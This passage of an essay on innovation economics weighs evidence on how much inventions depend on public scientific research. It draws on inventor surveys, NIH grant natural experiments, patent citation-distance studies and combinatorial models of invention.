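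Drugs were again the exception. According to Sampat, drug companies named public research as the most important outside source of new projects and the most important help in completing them. Makers of medical instruments relied on public research less often than other industries did. They tend to adopt technology from outside medicine. Ultrasound came out of submarine warfare, and the CT scanner drew heavily on computing. Walsh warned against generalising from drugs to other industries. This is a problem for the evidence on funding, because much of the best evidence comes from biomedical research.

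### Older science that companies don't remember using

Walsh acknowledged that the survey had captured only the flow of research reaching companies, not the stock they already had. The interviews for Project Hindsight missed older science in the same way.

Arts and Melluso, in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, tried to measure how much patents rely on science they don't cite. They collected phrases that first appeared in scientific papers, such as "monoclonal antibody", and searched for them in the full text of 7.7 million American patents. The average reused phrase was 46 years old when the inventors filed the patent, while the average scientific paper that patents cited was only 10 years old. Among patents that cited no papers, 95% contained at least one of these phrases.

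The 46-year figure should not be taken too literally. A patent for a bottle cap may mention polypropylene because the cap contains it, but its inventor needs a supplier of plastic more than knowledge of the original chemistry. Still, the gap between 46 and 10 years is large enough to suggest that inventors disproportionately cite, and probably remember, recent work.

Forgetting old science barely affects Mansfield's figure, because he deliberately excluded it. It does limit what we can conclude about the other 89% of products, though. Their makers didn't need academic research from the previous 15 years, or at least didn't think they did, but many of these products probably depended on research from decades earlier.

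### Accidents in the supply of research

Economists have tried to avoid relying on memory or imagination by looking for events that gave some fields more or less research for reasons unrelated to how promising those fields were. Clancy reviews several of these natural experiments in *More Science Leads to More Innovation*.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used the First World War to study what happens when scientists lose access to recent research. Journals from Germany and its allies began to reach Harvard's library almost two years late, while those from Allied countries arrived with barely any delay. American biochemists had relied heavily on work in the delayed journals, but American biologists had not, so the war cut some fields off much more than others. Scientists in the fields that lost the most access published less and were less likely to produce work that earned a Nobel nomination.

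To measure the effect on technology, the three economists looked for new words that appeared first in the titles of scientific papers and later in American patents. The new words that an average scientist introduced in one year eventually appeared in 0.43 patents. Scientists who had depended most on foreign work produced fewer such words after they lost access to it.

The war is a good test of whether recency matters, because scientists lost access only to the newest results and could still read everything from before 1914. Their work suffered, but this mostly shows that new science depends on other new science. The evidence for an effect on technology is weaker, because it tracks words that passed from papers to patents, and a word can be missing from patents without any invention having been lost. Clancy's example of such a word is "magnetron", which was introduced by Albert Hull, a physicist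 at General Electric.

The end of the Cold War provides another test, because the American government moved research money away from fields close to defence, such as physics, chemistry and electrical engineering, and towards computer science, oceanography and biology. Arora, Belenzon and Suh (2021) found that researchers in the fields that gained money published more papers than they otherwise would have, and that a larger share of patents then cited science in technologies that usually drew on those fields.

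Companies evidently use more science when there is more of it, but they might have made the same inventions anyway and just had more papers to cite. Arora and colleagues also found that patents citing science were more valuable: they received more citations, changed hands more often and raised the owner's stock price more. This correlation could arise because companies search the literature more for inventions they already expect to be important. As Clancy says, neither study quite attempts to show that more science leads to more technology.

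### Near-random grants at the National Institutes of Health

The best evidence that extra research causes extra inventions comes from how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. A committee of scientists ranks all the proposals in its scientific area, whatever disease they concern. But the NIH funds research on each disease from a separate budget, and it uses those rankings to choose among proposals on the same disease.

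This means a strong proposal that scores 8 out of 10 may come last in an excellent group of five, while a weak one that scores 4 comes top of a poor group. If both concern the same disease, the weak one may get the money. Near the cut-off, success depends largely on luck.

Azoulay and colleagues (2019) looked at the ten proposals closest to each disease's funding cut-off, five that just won funding and five that just missed. They compared combinations of disease and scientific area that were lucky around the cut-off with ones that were unlucky. An extra $10 million led to about 2.3 more related patents, or one for every $4.3 million. An ordinary comparison that didn't use this near-random variation gave 2.6. The similarity suggests that the agency's tendency to back promising areas did not account for most of the correlation between funding and patents.

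Tabakovic and Wollman (2019) got a broadly similar answer from college football. When an American university's team does better than expected, the university earns more from broadcasting, merchandise and donations, and spends some of the extra money on research. They found roughly one extra patent for every $2.6 million, and more licensing revenue, though Clancy describes these estimates as noisy.

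Research does cause patents at the margin, but it is harder to say whether it causes medicines. Sampat describes a study by Dorsey and colleagues (2009), in which American drug approvals stayed flat despite a sharp rise in NIH funding, and funding had little correlation with later approvals across nine disease areas. Blume-Kohut (2009) found that more NIH money was associated with more drugs in early trials, but found little evidence of an effect on the number in late trials. Neither study had anything like the near-random grants, and a drug can take longer to arrive than a few years of data can capture. Still, we would expect these results if many of the extra patents covered things that never reached patients.

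The near-random design is also limited for studying transformative inventions, because it covers only proposals that barely won or barely lost and averages over all the patents that follow. If one grant in several thousand led to something like antibiotics, the average number of patents would hardly change. Mansfield's thought experiment, by contrast, imagined losing all recent academic research at once. Webre points out that the average value of research is a poor guide to the value of the last dollar spent on it. Small budget changes mostly affect unknown researchers early in their careers, rather than the well-known scientists whose work companies use most.

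### Drugs and a 40% smaller agency

A 2025 study in *Science* by Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat examined a much larger cut. The Trump administration had proposed reducing the NIH budget by nearly 40%, so they worked out which past grants the agency would not have made with a budget that much smaller. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, they used the agency's priority rankings from 1980 to 2007 to label the bottom 40% of funded work "at-risk". They then searched for links to that work in the patents of 557 small-molecule drugs approved between 2000 and 2023.

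The number of drugs that seem to depend on at-risk grants varies enormously with the kind of link:

| Link to at-risk grants | Drugs | Share of 557 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A patent acknowledges support from an at-risk grant | 14 | 2.5% |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 11.7% |
| A patent cites at least one at-risk publication | 286 | 51.4% |

The 51.4% figure, which got most of the attention, is a poor measure of whether the research was necessary. In the surveys of inventors that Arts and Melluso cite, roughly 50 to 70% of the papers cited in patents had not been important to the invention. Clancy, in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, takes the results to illustrate the agency's foundational role in drug discovery.

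The figure is also close to what chance would produce. In all, 331 of the drugs had a patent citing some NIH-funded publication, and 286 of those, or 86%, had one citing at-risk work. Suppose that 40% of NIH publications came from at-risk grants. A patent that cited just four NIH publications at random would then include at least one from an at-risk grant with probability

$$1 - 0.6^4 \approx 87\%$$

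So the 51.4% mostly reflects how widely drug patents cite NIH research in general. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may thwart new medicines* goes too far in calling the at-risk science crucial for particular drugs, including the leukaemia drug Gleevec. Azoulay and colleagues themselves caution that a citation doesn't mean a drug could never have existed without the cited work.

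The 2.5% figure is almost certainly too low. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) notes that more than 90% of the relevant drug patents mention no government funding. The study also left out vaccines, gene therapies and other biological drugs. That is a big omission, since research cited by Sampat found that virtually all the important vaccines of the previous 25 years came from the public sector. Patents also rarely cite all the work behind them. For example, the first CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease owes something to Francisco Mojica's work on bacterial DNA in the early 1990s, but its patents don't cite that work.

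The middle figure, 11.7%, is perhaps the most sensible of the three, though the threshold of a quarter is arbitrary. Even if a drug depended heavily on at-risk papers, it might not have needed the at-risk grants. A charity or a foreign government might have paid for the same work, or the same scientist might have won a grant the following year.

Gleevec shows how hard it is to trace an invention's reliance on science to a single grant. The drug works by blocking BCR-ABL, the protein that causes chronic myeloid leukaemia, and it is difficult to see how chemists would have designed it before anyone knew what that protein did. There is therefore a strong case that Gleevec needed the discovery, but a much weaker one that it needed the lowest-ranked 40% of the NIH's grants.

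### More novel inventions depend more on public research

Most of the products in these studies were not transformative. A few older comparisons separate the more novel inventions from the rest, and all show a difference in the same direction. The first row below comes from Gellman's study of 121 innovations from 1953 to 1973, which Mansfield cites. The other rows come from studies in Sampat's review, where the more novel drugs are those that received priority review from the US Food and Drug Administration.

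| Measure | All | More novel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innovations based on inventions conceived at universities | 7% | 14% |
| Drugs with patents owned by the public sector | 9% | 17% |
| Drugs with university inventors | about 25% | about 33% |
| Drugs with patents citing public-sector patents or papers | 48% | nearly 67% |

If the pattern extends from drugs that deserve a faster review to transformative inventions, Mansfield's 11% is too low for them, perhaps by a factor of two or more. This estimate extrapolates from fairly small differences. The pattern could also arise because academics prefer unusual problems and companies prefer safe ones, so that more of the novel drugs come from universities even when the science behind them is old.

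In Cockburn and Henderson's 1996 study of 15 drugs, also in Sampat's review, public-sector researchers made the key enabling discovery for 11 of the drugs but helped to synthesise the compound for only two. In most cases a company still had to find a molecule that worked.

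## How closely patents are tied to scientific papers

Mansfield surveyed only a few dozen companies about their products, and the near-random grants cover only medical research. Patents cover nearly every industry over several decades, and each one lists earlier patents and sometimes scientific papers. Economists have used these lists to measure how closely millions of inventions are tied to published science. But most patents protect minor improvements, and some transformative inventions, such as the atomic bomb, were developed largely outside the public patent record.

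### Counting the steps from a patent to a paper

The standard measure is citation distance, which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones developed in *The Dual Frontier* (2017). A computer can work it out for every patent at once:

1. Give distance 1 to every patent that cites a scientific paper.
2. Give distance 2 to every remaining patent that cites a distance-1 patent.
3. Give distance 3 to every remaining patent that cites a distance-2 patent, and carry on until no more patents get a number.
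4. Label whatever is left as unconnected.

So if a patent $p$ cites no papers, its distance is one more than the smallest distance among the patents $q$ that it cites:

$$D(p) = 1 + \min_{q} D(q)$$

Suppose patent A, filed in 2000, describes a blood-sugar sensor and cites a chemistry paper from 1994. Patent B, filed in 2004, describes an insulin pump that uses the sensor, and it cites A but no papers. Patent C, filed in 2009, describes a belt clip for the pump and cites only B. Their distances from the paper are 1, 2 and 3 citations, and the paper was 6, 10 and 15 years old when the inventors filed.

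Now suppose the lawyer for patent C adds a citation to a 2007 paper on how patients carry medical devices. C's distance falls from 3 to 1 and its lag from 15 years to 2, although the clip is the same. Any later patent that cites C might also move closer to science.

The same method works for papers. A paper that a patent cites has distance 1, a paper that only such papers cite has distance 2, and so on. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (Esposito, 2026) traced papers funded by the US National Science Foundation forward to patents this way. The median path had three steps, so there were typically two other papers between the funded research and the patent. Counting only direct citations would miss most of these links.

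### How many patents connect to a paper

Ahmadpoor and Jones studied 4.8 million American patents from 1976 to 2015 and 32 million papers from 1945 to 2013. According to Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017), they could link 61% of the patents back to a paper, and 80% of the papers with at least one citation forward to a patent. The share for all published research must be lower, because it includes papers that were never cited.

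Only 0.76 million patents, or 16% of the total, cited a paper directly. They make up about a quarter of the patents that connect to a paper at any distance. Later datasets give somewhat higher shares. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2024) found direct citations in 20% of patents that public companies received between 1980 and 2010, and Arts and Melluso found them in 22% of all American patents granted since 1976.

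The 61% figure is hard to interpret because indirect links are easy to make. If 16% of patents cite a paper, a patent that cited ten others at random would have an 83% chance of being at a distance of 2 or less. Real patents are less connected than this because inventors mostly cite patents in their own field, and in some fields hardly anyone cites papers. On the other hand, the data leave out patents from before 1976, so an early patent can look unconnected because the patents it cites are missing.

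The differences between fields are more informative than the total. Molecular biology patents are closely tied to scientific papers, while patents for chairs, locks and envelopes are only distantly tied to them. *Open Science, Open Innovation?* (2025) scores each class of patents on its reliance on science, with 1 as the average. Peptides (short chains of amino acids, including some drugs) score 12.34.

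Even a distance of 1 doesn't show that an invention used a new phenomenon. Krieger and colleagues compare two patents in the same class, coin-operated machines. One is for a carousel that helps restock medical supplies. Its distance is 1 because it directly cites scientific articles, 15 in all, including some about how database systems had improved hospital operations. The other is Coca-Cola's patent for chilling drinks in a vending machine with a water mist, and its distance is 5. But the vending machine arguably depends on more surprising physics, even though it is much further from recent papers. In the early 1930s, the French physicist Georges Ranque found that spinning compressed air in a tube separates it into hot and cold streams, and the machine's vortex cooling devices presumably use this effect.

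### Direct users cite fairly recent papers

In Ahmadpoor and Jones's data, the average lag was 6.7 years for patents that cited a paper directly and about 20 years for patents at distance 6. Each extra step therefore added, on average,

$$\frac{20-6.7}{5} \approx 2.7 \text{ years}$$

Inventors who use papers directly tend to use recent ones, while other inventors rely indirectly on older research through the patents they build on. The belt clip in the example depends on the sensor's chemistry, but its designer only needed to know the pump's shape.

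Other data give similar lags for direct citations. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) uses 521,481 high-confidence citations from patents to papers. The median cited paper came out eight years before the patent, and only about 1% came out more than 38 years before. These lags are measured to the patent's publication, which can be years after the inventor files, so the eight-year median doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag than Ahmadpoor and Jones's average.

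Jones concluded that scientific discoveries pay off "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future", but his method would have had trouble detecting lags that long. The patents cover only 39 years, and each citation chain runs to the nearest paper, which may not be the most important one. For example, a patent on a better solar panel might cite a five-year-old paper on coatings and nothing on the photovoltaic effect, which Edmond Becquerel observed in 1839. The measured lag would be five years, even if the coating paper had only measured familiar effects more carefully.

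### Patents close to science are worth more

Patents that cite a paper directly are also more influential. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that they were about 52% likelier than average to be among the 5% of patents that later patents cite most. This raises a patent's chance of being in that group from 5% to about 7.6%. Since direct citers are about 16% of all patents, their share of the top group should be roughly

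$$0.16 \times 1.52 \approx 24\%$$

So about three-quarters of the most influential patents cited no paper, though many of them were probably only one step further away. The 52% does not mean that most important patents come directly from the scientific literature.

Economists also estimate a patent's value from how much a listed company's share price moves, relative to the market, when it receives the patent. They treat this movement as investors' estimate of the patent's worth. In a 2019 draft, Monika Schnitzer and Martin Watzinger put the average value at $39.8 million for patents that cite science and $26.4 million for others, according to ITIF's *Patents That Cite Scientific Articles are Worth 50 Percent More* (2019). This gap of about 50% doesn't adjust for other differences between the patents, and some of it arises because science is more common in lucrative industries.

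In the published version, Krieger and colleagues compared patents in the same technology that came out in the same week, and the gap fell to 20%. They also found that patents one step from science were worth 37% more than patents four steps away, while those two steps away were worth 23% more and those three steps away 7% more.

The standard method values patents by the stock market's reaction, but a company often receives several patents on the same day and the market reacts only once. IBM received two patents in the same technology class on one day in 1994. The one that cited science received 35 citations from later patents and the other received three, but the method values both at $4.53 million. This problem is common. For 82% of the patents that cited science, the same company received another patent that day that did not cite science.

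The estimates depend a lot on the method. Krieger and colleagues' preferred method puts the premium for citing science at 42%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 75%. If each week for each company gets equal weight, regardless of how many patents the company received that week, the premium is 4% and could easily be zero. Across 24 plausible ways of analyzing the data, the median premium was 22%. The median fell to 10.7% when they compared patents within the same company, so about half of the premium seems to reflect which companies use science.

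### Better science, and newer science

In *Science quality and the value of inventions*, Poege, Harhoff and colleagues (2019) asked whether it matters which papers a patent cites. They matched 43 million publications to 4.8 million patent families (sets of patents covering the same invention in different countries). They ranked each family by the most-cited paper among those it cited, counting only citations from other papers within three years of publication. The three-year limit mostly keeps a patent's success from raising the citation counts of its own sources.

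| Average value after adjusting for field and year | Top 10% of science | Bottom 10% of science | No paper cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations from later US patents within five years | 10.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Stock-market value ($ million) | 16.7 | 12.5 | 13.3 |

Patents that cite the best science are themselves cited twice as often as those that cite the worst, but their stock-market value is only about a third higher. Poege and colleagues describe them as twice as valuable, which is true only of citations. Investors may underrate these patents, or much of the benefit may go to other companies. By either measure, patents that cite only obscure papers are worth no more than patents that cite none.

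They also found that patents with shorter lags between paper and patent were more valuable at every level of science quality, with the largest difference for the best science. This is some of the most direct evidence from patents that it matters how recent the science is, not just whether a patent uses it, but it is still a correlation. In a fast-moving area, inventors cite recent papers because most papers are recent, and their patents collect citations quickly because many rivals are filing. Adjusting for field and year removes only some of this effect, because a broad technology field can contain both fast-moving and slow-moving areas.

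### Whether the science causes the value

As with the patents Arora and colleagues studied, companies or their lawyers may search the literature more thoroughly when they already expect an invention to be valuable. Skilled inventors could also both read more papers and have better ideas.

Several results suggest that this isn't the whole story. Krieger and colleagues found that patents whose wording was closer to that of the papers they cited were worth more, which padding the list of references wouldn't explain. Poege and colleagues left out cases where the same people or institutions had produced both the paper and the patent, and the pattern was almost unchanged, so brilliant scientists patenting their own work don't account for it.

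Arts and Melluso's count of scientific phrases also covers patents that cite no papers, where lawyers adding citations can't have affected the results. Among those patents, a one-standard-deviation increase in scientific phrases was associated with 23% higher stock-market value, or 8% higher when comparing patents from the same company.

However, differences between patent applicants account for about a third of the link that Poege and colleagues found, and other characteristics of the patents account for about half. Poege and colleagues point out that good science may improve an invention through some of these characteristics, so controlling for them could hide part of a real effect. The natural experiments on research funding show that extra research can cause extra patents, but not that citing science makes a particular patent more valuable. Using science probably adds some value to an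 ordinary corporate patent, though a gain of around 10% for the owner seems easier to defend than 50%.

Such a gain would be weak evidence about transformative inventions. A 10% premium could come from a small improvement to most patents or an enormous improvement to very few, and the history of technology depends much more on the second. Krieger and colleagues find that patents closer to science contain more unusual combinations of words, and that patents with such combinations tend to be worth more. This fits the idea that science helps inventors try stranger things, but a patent can have an unusual abstract without describing a transformative invention.

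### Citations that don't reflect use

Patent citations mainly help establish what was already known, so that an examiner can decide what the inventor may legally claim. This explains why inventors in surveys said that at least half of the papers cited in their patents hadn't mattered to the invention.

A citation's position in a patent gives some clue to its purpose, because lawyers and examiners add many of the front-page references, while references in the main text more often come from the inventors. *In-Text Patent Citations* (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019) found that only 24% of the academic articles cited on the front page also appeared in the text, and only 31% of those cited in the text appeared on the front page. Studies that use only front-page citations and studies that use only in-text citations therefore mostly count different papers. Marx and Fuegi's dataset *Reliance on Science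 in Patenting* now includes both kinds, and records whether the applicant or the examiner supplied each reference and how certain the match is.

Clancy reports that in Marx and Fuegi's data, the average patent cited almost no papers in 1980 and about four by 2020. Some of this increase plausibly reflects technology depending more on science, given the growth of biotechnology. But searching the literature also became far easier over those 40 years, so a patent on the same invention would probably cite more papers now than in 1980.

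Patents also seem to cite some papers because they are easy to find. Maddi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Discoverability matters*, found that patents disproportionately cite free articles on the websites of established journals and publishers. But when they compared abstracts, papers from journals that are entirely free to read were at least as close to the patents in content, especially when the citation was in the main text.

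Poege and colleagues found that patents almost never cited papers in the bottom half of their quality ranking, but cited about 40% of those in the top 1% and 80% of those in the top 0.01%. Excellent papers are probably more useful to inventors, but they are also better known, which may explain some of the difference. *The science papers that patents cite the most* (Nature, August 2026), which also examines why those papers are cited, has the same limitation. A paper can rank high because many inventors refer to it, even if no single invention needed it.

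### Science that patents use without citing

The opposite error may be at least as large. In surveys that Arts and Melluso review, between 30% and 65% of the patents whose inventors said they had relied on research cited no papers at all. If every patent with a citation really did rely on science, the 22% that cite a paper would imply a true share between

$$\frac{0.22}{1-0.30} \approx 31\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.22}{1-0.65} \approx 63\%$$

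This is very rough, because the surveys covered different patents and some of the 22% cite papers that didn't matter. But it suggests that most patents could rely on research in some way their inventors would recognise, even though 78% cite no papers.

Inventors often don't cite papers they certainly know. Arts and Melluso looked for patents that reused an idea from a paper one of the inventors had written, and only 36% cited the paper. Three scientists who discovered adiponectin, a hormone that fat tissue produces, didn't cite their discovery in their first patent on it a few years later.

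The bias against old papers matters even more for estimating lags. The probability that a patent cites the source of an idea it reuses falls steeply as the source ages and is almost zero after 25 years. The average citation lags of 6.7 to 10 years therefore greatly underestimate the age of the science that patents use.

Using the text instead gives an average age of 46 years, but that number is biased too. If one dates an invention by the newest phenomenon it needs, averaging over all its scientific phrases makes the science look too old. Suppose a gene-editing patent from 2014 contains only two such phrases, "plasmid", which dates from 1952, and "Cas9", which was about three years old. Their average age is around 32 years, but nobody could have made the invention before Cas9 was known. Neither citations nor phrases can identify the newest phenomenon an invention needs, because someone has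 to judge which ideas are necessary.

In the text data, 43% of the phrases that appear in both papers and patents appeared in a patent first. For example, the term "interleukin-7", which names an immune-system protein, first appeared in a patent that the company Immunex filed in 1988, and 997 scientific papers later used it. The true share might be higher than 43%, since the data include papers from 1901 onward but patents only from 1976. But a new phrase in a patent may be just a name for a component, so the figure only modestly supports the view that technology comes before science.

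New ideas also seem to spread through personal contact at first. In the first five years after a paper introduced a new scientific idea, 12% of the patents using that idea came from inventors who had helped write the paper, had worked with one of its authors, or shared a collaborator with one. Over the whole period the share was below 1%. Perhaps other inventors hadn't heard of the idea yet, or the paper left out practical knowledge they needed. An AI that had read every paper would know about the idea, but it might still lack the practical knowledge.

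### Old and new ideas in Chinese patents

Phrase matching has also made it possible to study Chinese patents, for which citations are a particularly bad guide. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) translated the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million patents and found a scientific phrase in 6.4 million of them, or about 96%. Arts and Melluso found the same share for American patents, although they searched the full text. Because nearly every patent contains a scientific phrase, finding one does little to show whether an invention relied on science. The phrases are more useful for finding out how old the ideas are and where they came from.

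Chen and Esposito called a phrase new if it had appeared in the literature within ten years of the patent application, and old otherwise. Among old phrases in 2025 patents, 41% came from the United States and 3% from China, shares that had changed little over time. Among new phrases, China's share rose from 7% in 2000 to 46% in 2025, while the American share fell from 21% to 12%.

China evidently built a very large patenting system on old ideas that mostly came from other countries. These ideas were published, so anyone with enough trained engineers could use them. Recent discoveries may still have been important, because Chinese inventors also used them and increasingly got them from Chinese laboratories.

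One of Chen and Esposito's examples is a battery cathode containing copper. The layered structure of the oxide and copper's ability to gain and lose electrons had both been known in China for decades. The cathode also depended on copper doing this reversibly inside such an oxide, which scientists in Beijing discovered shortly before the patent. Most of the phrases in the patent would be old, but the cathode counts as new science if the discovery revealed a new phenomenon, and as known principles if it was just a new measurement of a familiar one.

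## How inventors combine known parts, and what a discovery adds

The economist Brian Arthur argues that all inventions are made by combining things that already exist. The economist Charles Jones notes in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) that Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press.

Recombination works as a loop:

1. Start with a stock of components that already work.
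2. Join some of them into a candidate.
3. Test whether the candidate does anything useful.
4. Keep it if it does, and discard it otherwise.
5. Add the successes to the stock, so that later inventors can use each one as a single part.

In 2006 Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak simulated this loop with logic circuits. Their program started with one simple kind of gate, wired parts together at random, and kept any circuit that met one of a list of needs. It eventually produced circuits that could add 8-bit numbers, but only after producing simpler circuits and reusing them as parts.

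Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared inventors to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Each successful hybrid can be a parent in the next round, so new varieties make further ones possible. According to *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Arthur's principle implies that the number of inventions should grow faster than exponentially. The total number of US patents has grown only about exponentially, so something must be slowing the process. Weitzman's explanation was that people can think of new combinations much faster than they can turn them into something usable.

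### Why counting combinations misleads

With 100 components there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. A new component can pair with each of the old ones, which adds 100 pairs, or 2%. But if an invention can use any number of components, there are $2^{100}$ possible subsets, and the new component doubles that number, because each old subset can be used with or without it.

So one discovery seems to add either almost nothing or as much as everything before it. Most of the difference comes from how many parts an invention can have. If every invention combines exactly $m$ parts from a stock of $n$, one more component raises the number of combinations by a fraction

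$$\frac{m}{n-m+1}$$

For five parts out of 100, that is about 5%. The doubling appears only because most subsets of 100 components have around 50 parts, and almost none of those would do anything. When the economist Paul Romer presented calculations like this at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Even a machine that had tested a billion subsets a second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 0.03% of the total.

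The 2% figure is also misleading because it treats all components as equally useful. A new shape of screw head and the transistor would each add 100 pairs. So if discoveries matter more than other components, it must be because of what they can do rather than how many combinations they add.

### Most patents combine existing technology codes

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) measured recombination in US patents from 1790 to 2010. It represented components by technology codes, which patent examiners use to describe what is new about an invention. A patent counted as a new combination if no earlier patent had the same set of codes.

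About 60% of patents combined codes in a new way, and the other 40% reused an existing combination. At most 2% of patents can have been the first to use a code, because there are about 161,000 codes and the patent office had granted roughly 8 million patents by 2010. So at least about 58% combined existing codes in a new way.

Youn and colleagues found that the 60% rate had barely changed in two centuries. Charles Jones, however, cites a 2013 study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas in which the share of US patents with a new combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. Recombination is very common in both studies, but whether it appears to be increasing may depend on the method.

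Inventors don't choose their combinations at random. If they did, they would almost never choose the same one twice (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014, an earlier draft of the study). They also often combine technologies from the same broad class. Before 1930, about half of patents with several codes took all of them from a single class. This share fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War and has since returned to about half.

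### A technology code is not a scientific principle

Each patent code describes a structure, process or function, and examiners write codes to make patents easy to search, so we can't conclude that only 2% of inventions use anything fundamentally new. Code 505/160, for example, covers superconductors that work above 30 kelvin and are used for measuring or testing. Physicists discovered such superconductors in 1986, and the uses of that one discovery are spread over many codes. Many other codes cover mechanical details that involve no new physics.

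Recombinant DNA, the technique for splicing genes from one organism into another, clearly relied on new science. It used enzymes that cut DNA at specific sequences, and biologists had characterised those enzymes only a few years earlier. But the patent has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class, so the code measure makes it look like a narrow combination of related technologies.

The slowdown in new codes is also probably smaller than it looks. Youn and colleagues report that about 150,000 codes were in place by the late nineteenth century. Taken literally, this means the age of antibiotics, nuclear power and computers added only about 11,000. The likely explanation is that examiners who create a code also apply it to any old patent that fits. A code written in 1990 can therefore have an 1880 patent as its earliest member, and a count based on today's codes will date the code to 1880.

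Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, checked this for the 500 or so main classes into which the codes fall. The office's historical lists show that it added classes fairly steadily, at about two and a half a year, whereas today's classification makes it look as if most classes appeared in the nineteenth century and the pace then slowed. Every class in use in 2015 was created after 1899. Lafond and Kim didn't check the much finer codes, but the same distortion should affect them.

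Examiners also create classes for reasons that have little to do with technology. When the number of classes rose from 22 to 36 in 1868, the Commissioner of Patents explained that subjects such as sewing machines and builders' hardware had attracted so many inventors that he needed to split those subjects to share out the examiners' work.

Components can be defined more clearly in drugs. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) broke down anti-allergy drugs into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its chemical properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in a new way and 13% contained a group that hadn't appeared before. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups received more citations and a bigger stock-market reaction.

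Teng also built a model of the industry and fitted it to these data. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero, because new groups become harder and harder to find. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows how a modest number of new components could support a much larger number of inventions.

But even a functional group is not a scientific principle, so a drug made entirely of familiar groups can still depend on new science. For example, chemists could design one to block a receptor that biologists had discovered the year before, and the 79% would include it. The codes have the same problem, so neither study shows how many inventions used only known principles.

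### What a faster search would find

If inventors test many combinations and use only the best, it matters how quickly the best improves as they test more. Charles Jones derived a general answer. In his simplest case, the quality of a candidate follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance that it scores above $x$ is $e^{-x}$. Each extra point of quality makes a candidate about 2.7 times rarer. The best of $K$ candidates should therefore be near the score that only one candidate in $K$ exceeds, which is $\ln K$. Allowing for luck raises the average slightly:

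$$\text{average best of } K \approx \ln K + 0.58$$

Testing 1,000 times more candidates adds $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ to the best score. This nearly doubles the score, from 7.5 to 14.4, if people have already tested a thousand candidates, but raises it by about half, from 14.4 to 21.3, if they have tested a million.

Under the formula, doubling the number of possibilities also adds little to the expected best score. Someone who could test every subset of 100 components would expect a best score of about 70. A new component of average usefulness would double the number of subsets and raise that expected score by $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, or about 1%.

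On these assumptions, a searcher a thousand times faster than all human inventors would find better designs, but they would be far less than a thousand times better. Its advantage would be smallest in the fields people had already searched most thoroughly.

However, this result depends heavily on how rare the very best candidates are. The table shows the score that one candidate in a million exceeds, and the score that one in a billion exceeds.

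| Distribution of quality | One in a million | One in a billion | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, from 0 to 1 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 | 1.0 |
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 1.5 |
| Lognormal (its logarithm is normal, as above) | 116 | 402 | 3.5 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32 |

In the Pareto case, doubling the score makes a candidate only four times rarer, however high the score already is. There are always much better designs left to find, so speed helps far more.

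Nobody knows which row is closest to real technology. Jones gives some indirect evidence for thin tails. With a Pareto tail, each improvement is large, so a constant flow of valuable new ideas would be enough for steady economic growth, whereas with a thinner tail improvements are small and steady growth needs more and more of them. The annual numbers of patents and scientific papers have risen a great deal, as a thinner tail would require. This is fairly weak evidence, since companies also file more patents when the law or their rivals give them reason to.

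The gain from more search also depends on what "quality" measures. If the exponential distribution describes the logarithm of a design's usefulness instead of usefulness itself, then adding 6.9 to the score multiplies usefulness by 1,000. So the mathematics doesn't settle how much a very fast searcher would gain, but it does show that a thousand times more search need not give a thousand times more progress.

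The formula also treats each candidate as an independent draw, but inventors can learn from one failure that a whole family of designs will fail. In Jones's full model, steady growth requires researchers to evaluate all the combinations of an exponentially growing number of ingredients. They could only do that by ruling out nearly all the combinations without building them.

### Science helps most when parts interact

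Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, argue that science speeds up invention by leading inventors more directly to useful combinations, steering them away from hopeless ones, and giving them a reason to persist when early results are bad. They expected science to help most when components are highly coupled, meaning that changing one part alters how well the others work.

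Imagine a machine with ten parts and ten possible versions of each. If the parts don't affect one another, an inventor can choose the best version of each part separately, which takes 100 tests. If every part affects every other, the inventor may have to test all $10^{10}$ combinations. A theory that rules out eight of the ten versions of each part would reduce that number to $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

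| | Tests without the theory | Tests with the theory | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent parts | 100 | 20 | 5 times |
| Fully coupled parts | 10,000,000,000 | 1,024 | about 10 million times |

The same theory is convenient in one case and practically indispensable in the other, and most real products fall between the two. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* cites the heating element of a coffee maker as a part that engineers can change with little effect on the rest. Silicon is at the other extreme, because an impurity of 10 parts in a billion can change its resistance by a factor of more than 10,000. Someone testing silicon devices without knowing this would get results that seemed to vary at random.

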